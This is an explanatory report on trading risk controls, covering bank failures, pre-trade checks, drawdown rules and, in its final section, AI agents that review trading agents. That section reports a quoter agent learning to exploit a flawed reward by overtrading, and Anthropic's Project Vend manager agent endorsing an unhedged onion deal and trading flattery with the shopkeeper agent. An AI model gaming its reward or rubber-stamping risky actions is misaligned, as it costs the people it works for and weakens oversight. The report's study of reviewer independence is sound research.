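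Archegos told Credit Suisse that its other banks required larger deposits and adjusted them as the risk changed. Those banks' demands had used up Archegos's cash by the time Credit Suisse made its largest demand. Goldman Sachs, Deutsche Bank and Wells Fargo reported immaterial losses. But Nomura lost about $2.9 billion and Morgan Stanley about $1 billion, so better terms did not protect every bank. The size of each bank's positions and how fast it sold them probably mattered too.

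Even a bank that studies its own losses may draw too narrow a lesson. In March 2020, a year before Archegos defaulted, Credit Suisse lost $214 million on another hedge fund, Malachite, which had also exceeded its limits and paid fixed deposits. The bank then looked for similar clients only in the division that had dealt with Malachite, and found none. Archegos was a client of a different division. The bank also set up the oversight committee in response to Malachite, but the committee reviewed Archegos twice without getting its risk reduced.

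### When is a large loss a failure of risk management?

In a paper republished in 2022, Stulz distinguishes failures of risk management, such as flawed assessments by risk managers, from large losses on risks that were reasonable to accept given what the people in charge knew at the time.

Neither JPMorgan's board nor Credit Suisse's top executives had knowingly accepted these risks. Drew, Goldman and Hogan attended a meeting of the JPMorgan board's risk committee on 20 March 2012, but the committee did not hear about the portfolio's mounting losses or the breached limits. At Credit Suisse, the head of the investment bank and the group's chief risk officer could not recall hearing of Archegos before the evening of 24 March 2021, when it was already unable to pay. By Stulz's test, both cases were failures of risk management, and would have been even if prices had risen and the banks had made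 money.

Dimon's approval of the higher VaR limit is a harder case, because he had the authority to accept more risk. If he had examined the portfolio and decided it was worth keeping, the loss might have been only a bad bet. But he told the subcommittee that he could normally make such a decision in "seconds", relying on his risk team, which was relying on a new model that would soon make the breach disappear. The emailed request told Dimon that the office had increased its protection against credit losses, but he did not think raising the limit needed his own analysis. He therefore probably accepted the risk of the trades without weighing it.

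A firm that applied Stulz's distinction would investigate breaches that ended in profit as well as those that ended in loss. JPMorgan would then have had eight breaches of the investment office's stress limits to examine in 2011, before the portfolio tripled in size.

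## What do automatic limits prevent, and what do they cost?

JPMorgan's investment office stayed over one of its limits for 71 days because the limit worked only if someone decided to enforce it. An automatic limit blocks an order or reduces positions without anyone having to decide. Regulators require automatic checks on orders that firms send to exchanges by computer, mainly to catch mistakes. Many hedge funds have rules that cut positions once they have lost a certain amount. Those rules are harder to judge, because a forced sale sometimes costs more than keeping the position would have.

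### Checks before an order leaves the firm

The main regulator of American securities markets is the Securities and Exchange Commission. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, which applies to brokers that can trade directly on an exchange. Their systems must block two kinds of order:

- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital limit fixed in advance
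- orders whose price or size suggests a mistake, or that look like duplicates

The European Union's equivalent is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), which the industry calls RTS 6. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the EU's financial markets regulator, lists the five checks that firms should normally apply to everything they trade by algorithm:

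| Check | What it stops |
|---|---|
| Price collar | An order priced too far from the market |
| Maximum order value | An order worth too much money |
| Maximum order volume | An order for too many shares |
| Message limit | Too many orders, changes and cancellations |
| Execution throttle | A strategy that keeps repeating the same automatic trade |

None of the five checks measures the risk of a book. They treat an order to short $10 million of shares the same way whether it hedges a book or doubles its risk. The American capital limit is closer to a limit on a book, but it is usually based on dollar amounts rather than VaR.

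Firms must enforce these checks with hard blocks, which stop the order. They may add soft blocks at lower thresholds, which warn the trader but let her go ahead. ESMA thinks a trader should not be able to get round a hard block by changing the limit or slicing the order into smaller ones. Trading programs also routinely slice large orders, so ESMA expects firms to check the original order, each slice and the running total of the slices.

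RTS 6 also requires a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. ESMA has said that a single decision should be enough to do this. A person usually makes that decision, so a kill switch is automatic only if the firm connects it to a limit.

A kill switch, like a halt to all trading, leaves existing positions open, and it may cancel a hedge order that hasn't been filled yet. The firm may do better to cancel only the orders that would increase its risk.

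### Who controls the limits?

In the United States, the SEC requires brokers to keep these controls under their direct and exclusive control. According to the National Law Review, a broker may use technology from an outside supplier, but it may hand certain regulatory checks to a customer only if that customer is also a broker, is better placed to run them and isn't trading for its own account. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

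In Europe, ESMA wants traders, risk managers and compliance staff to set the limits together. Traders know how large an ordinary order is, but they can't change a hard block on their own. The trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk function must both monitor it in real time. ESMA does not count the head of the trading desk as independent, and it doubts that an IT department has enough authority to challenge a trader.

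Recent reviews suggest that most firms have the required checks but some manage them badly. *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate checks on orders, but some had not documented who was responsible for them, and some compliance staff had a weak understanding of how the checks worked. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) adds that the regulator asked two of the firms for formal assurances that they would make the necessary improvements.

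ESMA reached a similar view after a 2024 review with national supervisors. Most firms had built the checks into their trading, but their practices varied and were not always robust. In non-binding guidance from 2026, ESMA also tells firms to consider the risks of AI-generated trading signals when they set their limits.

FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), from the body that oversees American brokers, gives more specific failings, though not how common they are:

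- Some firms set limits at levels that made no sense for their business.
- Some exempted certain types of order from their price checks.
- Some let an exchange choose the limits for them.
- Some had no proper procedure for raising a limit during the day, or for making sure it returned to its old level afterwards.

The last failing could make an automatic limit useless. If nobody reverses a temporary increase, the system keeps enforcing a limit that no longer restrains anyone, much as happened when JPMorgan changed its VaR model.

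An automatic check also has to act before the trade. The Standard's *SFC fines Bright Smart Securities $2.8m for internal control failures* describes a Hong Kong broker that introduced a system to intercept customers' sham trades, but the system relied on staff, who stepped in only after a second offence.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 its software sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

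Knight was updating its order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched that function on, so when customers' orders arrived with the signal, the eighth server ran the old function.

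The old function originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere and did not retest the function, so on 1 August the function kept sending orders. Knight made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders and ended up with unwanted positions of $3.5 billion long and $3.15 billion short. It lost more than $460 million.

Knight had several controls that might have limited the damage:

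| Control | What it did |
|---|---|
| Checks on orders entering the router | Passed the 212 orders, which were genuine |
| Check on orders leaving the router | Knight had no adequate one |
| Cap on how far an order's price could be from the market | Did not cover these orders, because they arrived before the market opened |
| $2 million limit on the account that received the shares | Could not block orders, because Knight had not linked it to the router |
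| Screen showing the firm's positions | Showed the account growing, but not its limit, and gave no alert |
| 97 automatic emails before the market opened | Mentioned the old function by name, but nobody acted on them |

The $2 million limit would have been sufficient if it had worked. Knight's unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion, so at the average rate they would have passed $2 million in less than a second. The limit applied to gross size, which mattered because the net size at the end was only $350 million.

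Knight also had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system. Its technicians tried to repair the router while it was trading, and removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. The old function then started on those servers too. A kill switch might have limited the loss, but someone would have had to use it before anyone understood the fault.

Knight already had a system that automatically stopped some of one trading group's strategies when their losses passed a limit, but it had not applied the idea to the router. After a desk mistakenly traded on test data in October 2011 and lost nearly $7.5 million, Knight fixed only that problem. The router's later losses pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

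### Citigroup's basket order

Citigroup had many more working controls than Knight when one of its London traders made a mistake on 2 May 2022. The trader wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares to hedge a client's trade. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value. Each unit cost about $7,700, so the basket came to $444 billion.

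The screen should have made this obvious. But a data feed was down, and the software used a price of −1 for each unit. The trader saw a value of −58 million, which looked right for a sale of $58 million, and continued. The order then met these checks:

| Check | Result | Amount left |
|---|---|---|
| Soft blocks: 711 warnings in one window, with 18 visible at a time | The trader overrode them without scrolling down | $444 billion |
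| Hard blocks on any single order above $2 billion or 200 million shares | Cancelled 58 of the 349 orders | $196 billion |
| Final confirmation, showing the total value | The trader clicked "OK" | $196 billion |
| Checks on entering the trading algorithm | Rejected seven orders because of missing data and closed markets | $189 billion |
| Four controls during trading | Suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion | $24.6 billion, after $1.4 billion of sales |

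The algorithm was spreading the sales over the day, which gave the bank some time to stop them. Eleven minutes after sending the order, the trader noticed that the desk's exposure was wrong, and needed several attempts to cancel the rest of the order. By then the bank had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and an index of European shares had briefly fallen by about 4%. Citigroup lost $48 million.

The monitoring staff did not stop the order. One team was covering for absent colleagues and phoning other desks to find out why the market had fallen, and it did not pass on the 284 alerts about large orders. A second team's system had filtered out all but eight of the alerts, and that team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

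Citigroup's main weakness was that it had a hard limit on each order in a basket but none on the basket as a whole. At $2 billion each, 349 orders could have totalled $698 billion without triggering that limit. Giving each child book a budget without checking the parent book creates the same problem. The bank's New York desk had used a hard limit on whole baskets since 2013, and the FCA says that one in London would have cancelled the entire basket.

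Another control should have suspended a share once its price had moved 5% since the order arrived, but Citigroup had raised the threshold to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and never reviewed it. At 15%, the control suspended only eight orders. The missing data also weakened the soft block on the basket's total value, which displayed a message that the total was unavailable. A safer system would refuse any order it could not value.

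The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it another £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024). The bank then introduced a hard limit of $4 billion per basket in London. This limit is still 69 times what the trader meant to sell, so it guards against enormous mistakes but not excessive risk. A hard limit of $100 million would catch much smaller mistakes, but traders would need approval for every larger basket, including urgent hedges.

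### How hedge funds cut a losing manager

Checks on orders don't stop a book from losing money through ordinary trades. Multi-manager hedge funds limit such losses with drawdown rules, which reduce a manager's capital at one level of loss and close the book at a higher one. Press accounts of Millennium Management, one of the largest such funds, usually give the levels as 5% and 7.5%. Michael Platt, a co-founder of BlueCrest Capital, described tighter limits in Jack Schwager's book *Hedge Fund Market Wizards* (2012). BlueCrest halved a trader's allocation after a 3% loss and withdrew the rest if he then lost 3% of what remained.

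For a manager with $1 billion, these rules work out as follows, taking Millennium's 7.5% as a share of the original capital:

| | 5% and 7.5% | 3%, then 3% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Loss that halves the book to $500 million | $50 million | $30 million |
| Further loss that closes it | $25 million | $15 million |
| Total loss at closure | $75 million | $45 million |

The first cut slows further losses. If the manager's strategy loses another 2% after the cut halves her capital, the fund loses $10 million instead of $20 million. The cut also slows any recovery, because she now has to make 10% on $500 million to win back the $50 million.

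The fund can still lose more than $75 million. Suppose she has lost $45 million, just short of the first level, and the book falls 4% overnight. Her loss reaches $85 million before anyone can trade. A manager close to the second level may also be tempted to gamble, since she expects to lose the book anyway and the fund would bear any further loss. So the fund also needs limits on the size and risk of her positions.

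These rules also affect managers who never trigger them. Suppose the $1 billion book makes an average of $30 million a year with a volatility of $40 million, a Sharpe ratio of 0.75 if we ignore interest. If its profits follow a random walk around that average, and the fund measures losses from the book's highest point, the manager will reach the 5% level after about 3.2 years on average. If she halves all her positions, the average rises to about 34 years. A manager who values her job will probably take much less risk than her limits allow, and halving her positions would cost the fund an average of $15 million a year.

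Measuring losses from the starting capital gives successful managers more room for losses. Platt said that a BlueCrest trader who had made $20 million on a $100 million allocation could lose $23 million before the first cut. This encourages traders to take more risk when they are doing well, but the fund can lose a whole year's profit before the rule takes effect.

### Positions that look safe

An automatic limit can only enforce the measure its designers chose, and traders may look for positions whose risk the measure understates. Ju and Pearson (1999), in *Using Value-at-Risk to Control Risk Taking*, studied what happens when a trader knows how the firm estimates VaR. The firm estimates volatilities and correlations from past returns, so some estimates are too high and others too low. Even if the estimates are right on average, a trader who wants to take more risk without breaching the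 limit will choose positions for which they are too low.

The effect can be large. Suppose she can trade 50 shares with normally distributed returns, and she picks the mix with the lowest measured volatility. If the firm's estimates come from *T* days of data on *n* shares, the true volatility of her book is roughly

1 / (1 − *n*/*T*)

times the measured one. With 100 days of data, her book is about twice as risky as the firm believes. With 250 days, it is about 25% riskier, and with 1,000 days about 5%. She need not intend to deceive anyone, because a program that searches for the lowest-risk portfolio will make the same choice.

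The risk officer can largely correct this by measuring the trader's book on data she didn't use to choose it. He can also use a longer history, though older data may no longer describe the market. A limit on gross size doesn't depend on these estimates.

Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, found that even when a firm's estimates are perfect, a trader can meet a VaR limit by protecting herself against moderately bad outcomes and leaving the worst ones unprotected. The limit allows this because VaR ignores the size of the worst losses. Protection against a crash is expensive because everyone wants to be paid when markets have collapsed, so she has a reason to go without it.

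A hypothetical book has 100 equally likely outcomes and a 95% VaR limit of $10 million. It loses $20 million in the five worst outcomes and $12 million in the next ten, so its VaR is $12 million, which is over the limit. Options let the trader buy or sell protection against each outcome. A contract that pays $1 in a particular one of the ten moderately bad outcomes costs 1.5 cents, and one that pays $1 in a particular one of the five worst costs 3 cents.

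She needs an extra $2 million in each of the ten moderately bad outcomes, which costs 10 × $2 million × 0.015 = $300,000. She raises the money by selling $2 million of protection against each of the five worst, since 5 × $2 million × 0.03 is also $300,000:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in the five worst outcomes | $20 million | $22 million |
| Loss in the next ten | $12 million | $10 million |
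| VaR at 95% | $12 million | $10 million |
| Expected shortfall, worst 5% | $20 million | $22 million |

The book now meets its limit but would lose more in a crash. Its average profit has also risen by $100,000, because she sold expensive protection and bought cheap protection. The limit has given her a reason to increase the book's worst losses.

Basak and Shapiro propose limiting the expected size of losses instead of their probability. A limit on expected shortfall would have blocked the trades in this example. Another remedy is to measure VaR more often. In Basak and Shapiro's model, the limit applies to a single future date, so the trader can plan around it. Cuoco, He and Isaenko (2008), in *Optimal Dynamic Trading Strategies with Risk Limits*, assume that the firm keeps recalculating VaR as prices change, and find that a trader under such a limit always takes less risk than she would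 without one. A daily VaR limit is therefore probably less harmful than Basak and Shapiro's result suggests, though a trader can still use it to hide losses that are rare on any one day.

### When many funds cut at once

Drawdown rules assume that a manager can sell without moving the price much. That may be true when one manager sells, but not when ten with the same positions sell together. Suppose ten managers each have $100 million of capital and $400 million of the same shares, and every $1 billion of selling lowers the price by 1%. If the shares then fall 1.25%, each manager loses 5% of their capital and must sell half their shares.

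If only one manager had to sell, her $200 million of sales would lower the price by 0.2% and her loss would grow to 5.6%. When all ten sell, they lower the price by 2% and each loss grows to 11%. That is past the 7.5% level, so they all have to sell the other half, and each ends up with a loss of 13%, less than half of which came from the original fall in price.

Something like this seems to have happened in August 2007 to funds that used computer models to choose shares. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of this kind. Each day it buys shares that have just done badly and shorts those that have just done well. With $4 of long positions and $4 of short positions for every $1 of capital, and no trading costs, it returned:

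| August 2007 | Return on the day | Total since Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7th | −4.6% | −4.6% |
| Wednesday 8th | −11.3% | −15.4% |
| Thursday 9th | −11.4% | −25.1% |
| Friday 10th | +23.7% | −7.4% |

Khandani and Lo think that at least one large fund began selling quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses elsewhere. Its sales moved prices against other funds with similar positions, and some of them reduced those positions too. Khandani and Lo inferred this from share prices because they did not have the funds' trading records. But the rebound on Friday fits this explanation well, since prices that fall only because of forced selling should recover when the selling stops.

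A fund that checked its drawdown levels at the end of each day would have done nothing on Tuesday. By Wednesday evening, the book's losses had passed both levels. Closing it then would have locked in a 15.4% loss, about twice the loss of a fund that held until Friday.

However, nobody knew on Wednesday that prices would recover on Friday. With twice the leverage, the same strategy would have lost about 46% by Thursday evening, and its lenders might have closed it before the rebound. Cutting positions early can also make sense for each fund even if it hurts them all, because the first to sell gets the best price. The better protection is to start with less leverage, so that an ordinary loss doesn't force a sale.

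A multi-manager fund can also reduce the damage from its own rules. It can give managers with similar positions different loss limits, so that they don't all sell on the same day. It can offer a losing manager's positions to its other managers before selling them in the market. Platt said that BlueCrest did this and liquidated only what the other traders did not want.

### Does stopping a loss save money?

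Even when a sale doesn't move the price, it helps only if the position would have gone on doing badly. Kaminski and Lo, in *When Do Stop-Loss Rules Stop Losses?* (2007), express this as

change in average return = *p* × (*r* − *m*)

where *p* is the fraction of time that the rule keeps the investor out, *r* is the return on the safe asset held instead, and *m* is the average return the position would have earned during that time. Suppose a rule keeps the $1 billion book closed for 10% of the time. The result depends on what tends to follow a loss:

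| After a loss, the book would have earned | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|
| 3% a year more than the safe asset, as usual | Costs $3 million a year |
| 8% more, because losses tend to reverse | Costs $8 million a year |
| 2% less, because losses tend to continue | Gains $2 million a year |

If returns follow a random walk, past losses have no bearing on future returns, so a stop always lowers the average return of a position worth holding. If returns trend, a stop can raise it. Kaminski and Lo show that this happens if the correlation between one period's return and the next is at least as high as the single-period Sharpe ratio. For a book with a yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.75, this condition requires a monthly correlation of at least about 0.22, which would be an unusually strong trend. Weaker trends may also be enough, depending on the stop rule.

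They also tested rules that moved from American shares into government bonds after a loss, using monthly data from 1950 to 2004. While out of shares, some rules earned between 0.5 and 1 percentage points a month more than staying invested would have. This evidence is about the share market as a whole, but managers at multi-manager funds usually hedge away most of their exposure to the market, and the events of August 2007 suggest that their losses can reverse very quickly.

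A fund might reasonably accept a lower average return in exchange for smaller losses. It may also gain from the rule even if returns follow a random walk, because it doesn't know which of its managers are skilled. Suppose half of them have the skill assumed earlier and make $30 million a year on average, while the other half make nothing on average. All have a volatility of $40 million. In their first year, about 7% of the skilled managers and 21% of the unskilled will fall $50 million below their starting capital.

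So only a quarter of the managers who reach that level are skilled. If the fund restored their full books, managers at that level would make an average of $7.5 million a year each, whereas a new manager from the same pool would average $15 million. The fund does better on average by moving the capital, although it will sometimes take it from a skilled manager who was unlucky.

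## Can a reviewing agent restrain a trading agent?

A drawdown rule is triggered by losses whether they come from poor judgement or bad luck, and a human risk officer is too slow to check a program's orders. An AI reviewer might avoid both problems. The experiment closest to a reduce-only risk officer involved market making on a betting exchange, and the AI company Anthropic has tried something similar in a small shop. Trading systems built on language models often include a risk agent, though few researchers have measured what it adds.

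### A quoter and a risk manager

A market maker offers to buy an asset at one price and to sell it at a slightly higher one. If traders accept both offers, it earns the difference, called the spread. If they accept only one, it holds a position, called inventory. This position often loses value, because better-informed traders tend to accept an offer just before the price moves against the market maker.

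In a master's thesis at the London School of Economics, *Cooperative Multi-Agent Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books*, Lejmi (2026) trained agents to make markets on Polymarket, an exchange where people bet on events. The contracts paid out according to whether Bitcoin rose or fell over five minutes. The agents learned by trial and error in a simulator that replayed recorded orders.

Lejmi divided the market maker's job between two agents. The quoter chooses one of 17 sets of offers, or makes none. The risk manager never makes an offer. At each step it has 21 choices:

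- do nothing
- close a quarter, a half or all of the losing, winning, long or short positions (12 choices)
- close one of up to eight individual positions, which it sees ranked from worst to best (8 choices)

A closing order trades at once at the best price available, so it usually costs the desk money. The risk manager has only part of a reduce-only officer's authority. It can force positions to be closed but can't refuse a quote, so the quoter may open a new position at the next step.

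In the plain version of this desk, the two agents divide its profit as follows:

quoter's reward = spread captured on its trades

risk manager's reward = change in the value of the inventory − cost of closing

Lejmi compared this with two single agents that did the whole job, and with three desks whose rewards he had repaired. The older single agent follows a published design. The improved one sees more of the market, has a wider choice of offers and has a tighter cap on its inventory. The results come from a day of trading that the agents had not seen in training. They are in ticks, the smallest amount by which a price can change:

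| Version | Average result per episode | Units traded per step | Average inventory | Steps with no quote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older single agent | −46.1 | 0.056 | 1.108 | 19.2% |
| Improved single agent | −9.6 | 0.032 | 0.366 | 4.4% |
| Desk, plain split | −72.3 | 0.112 | 0.241 | 1.6% |
| Desk, shared reward | −41.0 | 0.068 | 0.172 | 4.7% |
| Desk, quoter charged for later price moves | −5.9 | 0.032 | 0.082 | 20.4% |
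| Desk, all repairs | −4.3 | 0.022 | 0.060 | 19.7% |

None of the six made money on average, and simply adding a risk manager produced the worst result of all.

### Why separation alone made the quoter trade more

Suppose the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices is 50 ticks, and the quoter buys one unit at 49 from someone who knows that the price is about to fall. The midpoint drops to 45. The quoter receives +1 for buying below the original midpoint, the risk manager receives −5 for the fall in the midpoint, and the desk loses 4 overall. Under the plain split, the quoter gains from every such trade however far the price falls, so it learns to trade as much as possible.

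The repairs make the quoter bear some of the later loss. With shared reward, each agent receives 70% of its own reward plus 15% of the desk's total. In the next version, the quoter instead pays 0.3 ticks for each tick that the price moves against it in the five steps after a trade. The version with all repairs uses the shared reward and half that charge. If the whole fall happens within those five steps and the risk manager doesn't close the position, the quoter's rewards are:

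| Version | Quoter's reward for this trade | Fall in price at which the quoter breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| Plain split | +1.0 | None |
| Shared reward | +0.1 | 5.7 ticks |
| Charge for later price moves | −0.5 | 3.3 ticks |
| All repairs | −0.65 | 2.8 ticks |

This explains why sharing the reward helped much less than the charge did. With shared reward, the quoter still comes out slightly ahead on a trade that costs the desk 4 ticks. The desk breaks even at a fall of only 1 tick, so even the best version rewards some losing trades.

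Further training made the problem worse. The plain desk's result on unseen markets fell from −47.3 ticks about a quarter of the way through training to −71.5 by the end, although the agents' rewards in training kept improving. Over the same period, the desk's average inventory rose by 21% and its trading by 27%.

The risk manager kept inventory low. The plain desk held a third less inventory than the improved single agent but lost more than seven times as much money. It also traded 3.5 times the volume, though some of that volume may have come from the risk manager's own closing orders. A risk report that showed only inventory would have made the plain desk look safer. Closing a position quickly doesn't recover what the desk lost by trading with someone better informed, and it adds the cost of another trade.

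This is the same incentive problem that a trader's bonus creates, and a reviewer who can only close positions afterwards doesn't change it. A veto might have done more, since it could have blocked some of the bad trades.

### How much did the risk manager contribute?

The repaired desks improved partly by trading less. A market maker that never quotes has a result of zero, which would beat every agent in the table. Lejmi therefore decided to treat a better result as withdrawal from trading if the share of steps with no quote also rose sharply. That share rose from 1.6% under the plain split to about 20% in the two best desks, so their results look at least partly like withdrawal.

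But desks with the charge also lost less on each trade. Over a 250-step episode, the plain desk traded about 28 units and lost roughly 2.6 ticks on each, while the desk with the charge traded about 8 units and lost about 0.7 ticks on each. The quoter seems to have become more selective as well as less active.

In a further test, the finished agents traded on 48 stretches of unseen data, always taking the action they rated highest. The plain desk lost money in 45. The desk with the charge lost money in 6 and gained 133 ticks in total, while the fully repaired desk lost money in 8 and gained 67. This is good evidence that the repairs prevented large losses, but weaker evidence of profit, because average results were still negative in the regular tests during training, where the agents chose partly at random.

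It is less clear that the second agent helped. The fully repaired desk did better than the improved single agent (−4.3 against −9.6), but the single agent was never charged for later price moves, which seems to have been the most effective repair. A fairer comparison would add that charge to the single agent, or retrain the desk with a risk manager that can only do nothing. If that retrained desk also lost about 6 ticks, the risk manager would be adding very little.

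A loss stop may also have contributed. This fixed rule barred the fully repaired desk from opening new positions once an episode's loss passed a threshold. At the start of training, before either agent had learned anything, the stop limited that desk's loss to about 17 ticks, while the other desks were losing about 72.

Lejmi trained each version only once, from a single random seed. The 3.7-tick gap between the improved single agent and the desk with the charge is about as large as the variation between tests during training, so another run might reverse it. The training data covered four days of one kind of contract. The simulator charged no fees, and the recorded traders could not react to the agents. The improved single agent also differed from the older one in several ways, so its better result can't be attributed to any one of them.

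The risk manager in this experiment was also not a risk officer in the Basel Committee's sense. It could only close positions, but its reward rose when the inventory gained value, so it had a reason to keep positions it expected to profit from. Lejmi suggests letting a future version trade related contracts as hedges. Comparing the two versions would directly test what a reduce-only officer loses by not hedging.

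### A manager for an AI shopkeeper

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a less controlled experiment with real money. An agent called Claudius, a version of the Claude model, ran small shops in the company's offices, finding suppliers, setting prices and dealing with customers. In the first phase it lost money, partly because it gave discounts freely. For the second phase, Anthropic added a manager agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets, and Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions.

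| Measure | Change after the manager arrived |
|---|---|
| Discounts | Down about 80% |
| Items given away | Down by half |
| Refunds | Tripled |
| Store credits | Doubled |
| Requests to treat customers leniently | Over 100 refused, about eight times as many approved |

The manager approved about 89% of these requests. A high approval rate doesn't prove that a review is weak, since the risk managers in Berg's mortgage study also approved most applications. The refunds and credits are more worrying, because they can cost more than the discounts they replace. Suppose, with invented figures, that a shop used to give 50 discounts of $2 and 10 refunds of $10 a month, for a total of $200. Cutting the discounts by 80% and tripling the refunds would raise the total to $320, but the manager would look successful to anyone who counted only the discounts.

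The shops started to make money, but Anthropic thinks this may have been despite the manager. It thinks the manager shared many of the shopkeeper's weaknesses because both agents ran on the same underlying model. It also suspects that training models to be helpful led them to make business decisions the way a friend who wants to be nice would.

In one of their shared mistakes, neither Claudius nor the manager agent objected to a risky trade. An engineer asked Claudius to fix a price now for a large quantity of onions in January. The manager called the idea brilliant and proposed terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. If onions cost more than that in January, the shop would pay the customer the difference, and if they cost less, the customer would pay the shop. This gave the shop an unhedged short position in onions, on which it would have owed $160 at a price of $1.05 a pound. The manager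 cancelled the deal only after an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans onion futures.

Factors other than the shared model may also have contributed. The manager had a revenue target of $15,000 for the quarter, which gave it a reason to welcome new business. The two agents also exchanged messages constantly, sometimes through the night, and began congratulating each other on "eternal transcendence". Anthropic did not report trying a manager that ran on a different model or had no sales target, so the experiment can't separate these causes. Anthropic also upgraded the models and tools during the second phase, so it's hard to tell how much of any change was due to the manager.

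A required procedure worked better than the manager did. Anthropic instructed Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates lengthened, but both became more realistic. This check did not depend on a second agent being willing to refuse. Anthropic later reduced some of the manager's faults with firmer instructions, so the manager's early record may understate what such an agent could do.

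### Risk roles in language-model trading systems

Researchers began giving language-model agents the job titles of a trading firm before testing whether the division of labour helped. *TradingAgents* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) simulates a firm with analysts, researchers, a trader and a risk team. Three agents on the risk team discuss each of the trader's decisions, with one arguing for taking risk, one neutral and one cautious. A fund manager agent then decides how to adjust the trade and approves it. This arrangement is closer to an investment committee than to a risk officer, since one member's role is to argue for more risk.

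Xiao and colleagues credit the risk team's debates with keeping losses small, but their results don't show this because the main comparison has no version of the system without the risk team. In a test on the first three months of 2024, the system's worst drawdown on Apple shares was 0.9%. A simple rule based on two price indicators, with no risk team, had a drawdown of 1.1% on Apple and smaller drawdowns than the system's on Google and Amazon. The rule earned far less, so the system may well have been the better trader.

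FinCon, another system from 2024, relies on feedback instead. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes it as a manager overseeing several analysts. The system revises its beliefs about investments, expressed in words, from one trading episode to the next. Such feedback may improve later decisions but, unlike a veto, does not stop the current one.

The survey covers 185 studies, of which 80 tested a system that chose trades and measured the results. Xia and colleagues find that researchers often include risk mechanisms in a system's design but that these are "rarely isolated in empirical evaluation". They also consider it unsettled whether several agents trade better than one with the same information and computing budget. A team of ten agents might do better only because it does ten times as much analysis. They recommend removing one role at a time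 and recording which agent proposed or vetoed each action.

### What happens when researchers remove the reviewer?

In *ContestTrade* (2025), a language model reviews the evidence behind each trading signal before the system allocates money. The paper reports an ablation, a test that reruns the system with one part removed. Without the reviewer, the Sharpe ratio fell from 3.12 to 2.57 and the worst drawdown rose to 13.5%.

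That is limited evidence in favour of reviewing agents. Removing the research tools that supply the traders' evidence raised the drawdown further, to 20.6%, so better information seems to have done more to limit large losses than the judge did. The judge also assesses whether a signal is convincing, which is a different task from controlling how much the fund could lose. According to the paper, stronger conclusions would need more periods and repeated runs.

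Other ablations remove a fixed rule instead of an agent. *TradingGroup* (Tian, Salim and Xue, 2025) tested a system with five language-model agents and an automatic stop-loss module. On Tesla shares, the risk controls cut the return by 77% but reduced volatility and drawdown. On Netflix shares, the return was highest without the module.

In *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026), the rule caps position sizes. Without the cap, the average return rose from 42.3% to 46.8%, the worst drawdown rose from 2.5% to 2.9%, and the number of rejected orders almost tripled, from 22.0 to 62.3. Tightening the cap to 20% of the portfolio per position lowered the return to 24.3%. These figures come from only three runs in an artificial market, but both papers suggest the usual tradeoff of some profit for smaller losses.

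In *CLQT*, Qu and Chen (2026) give an agent powers closer to those of a real risk officer. It can reject a proposed portfolio and ask the portfolio manager agent to revise it. They tested 13 versions of the system over a simulated year but never removed the risk officer alone. When they removed other parts, the worst drawdown stayed between 3.2% and 4.7%. The system could not borrow or short shares, which may have prevented most of the losses a risk officer would otherwise have had to stop.

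Ablations are worth running because an agent with a sensible role can make a system worse. In *Toward Expert Investment Teams*, Miyazaki, Roberts and colleagues (2026) removed agents one at a time from a team that traded shares in large Japanese companies, and the Sharpe ratio often rose. The team had no risk agent, so the finding doesn't show that risk agents are harmful.

A reviewing agent also has to do better than simpler alternatives. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), adding four risk rules to the trading agents' instructions reduced the worst drawdown by about 8 percentage points, mostly because the agents held fewer shares. If a study compares a risk agent only with no risk control, the measured benefit could be one that a few sentences of instructions would also have provided.

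### What would make a reviewer independent?

The simplest change is to run the reviewer on a different model from the trading agent. Suppose the trading agent proposes 100 bad trades, and a reviewer that judged them independently would approve 30. If the reviewer instead repeats the trading agent's mistake on half of them and judges the other half independently, it approves 50 + 15 = 65, so the shared mistakes halve the number of bad trades it blocks, from 70 to 35.

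Language models tend to favour their own output, so Qu and Chen used a model from outside the group under test to judge how well each agent's decisions followed from its analysis. They repeated the scoring with a judge from a different family of models and reached the same main finding. A firm could likewise choose a reviewing agent built on a different model from its trading agent. Models from different developers may still share some errors, because they learn from much of the same text. Xia and colleagues warn that agents built on similar models and data may all trade in the same direction.

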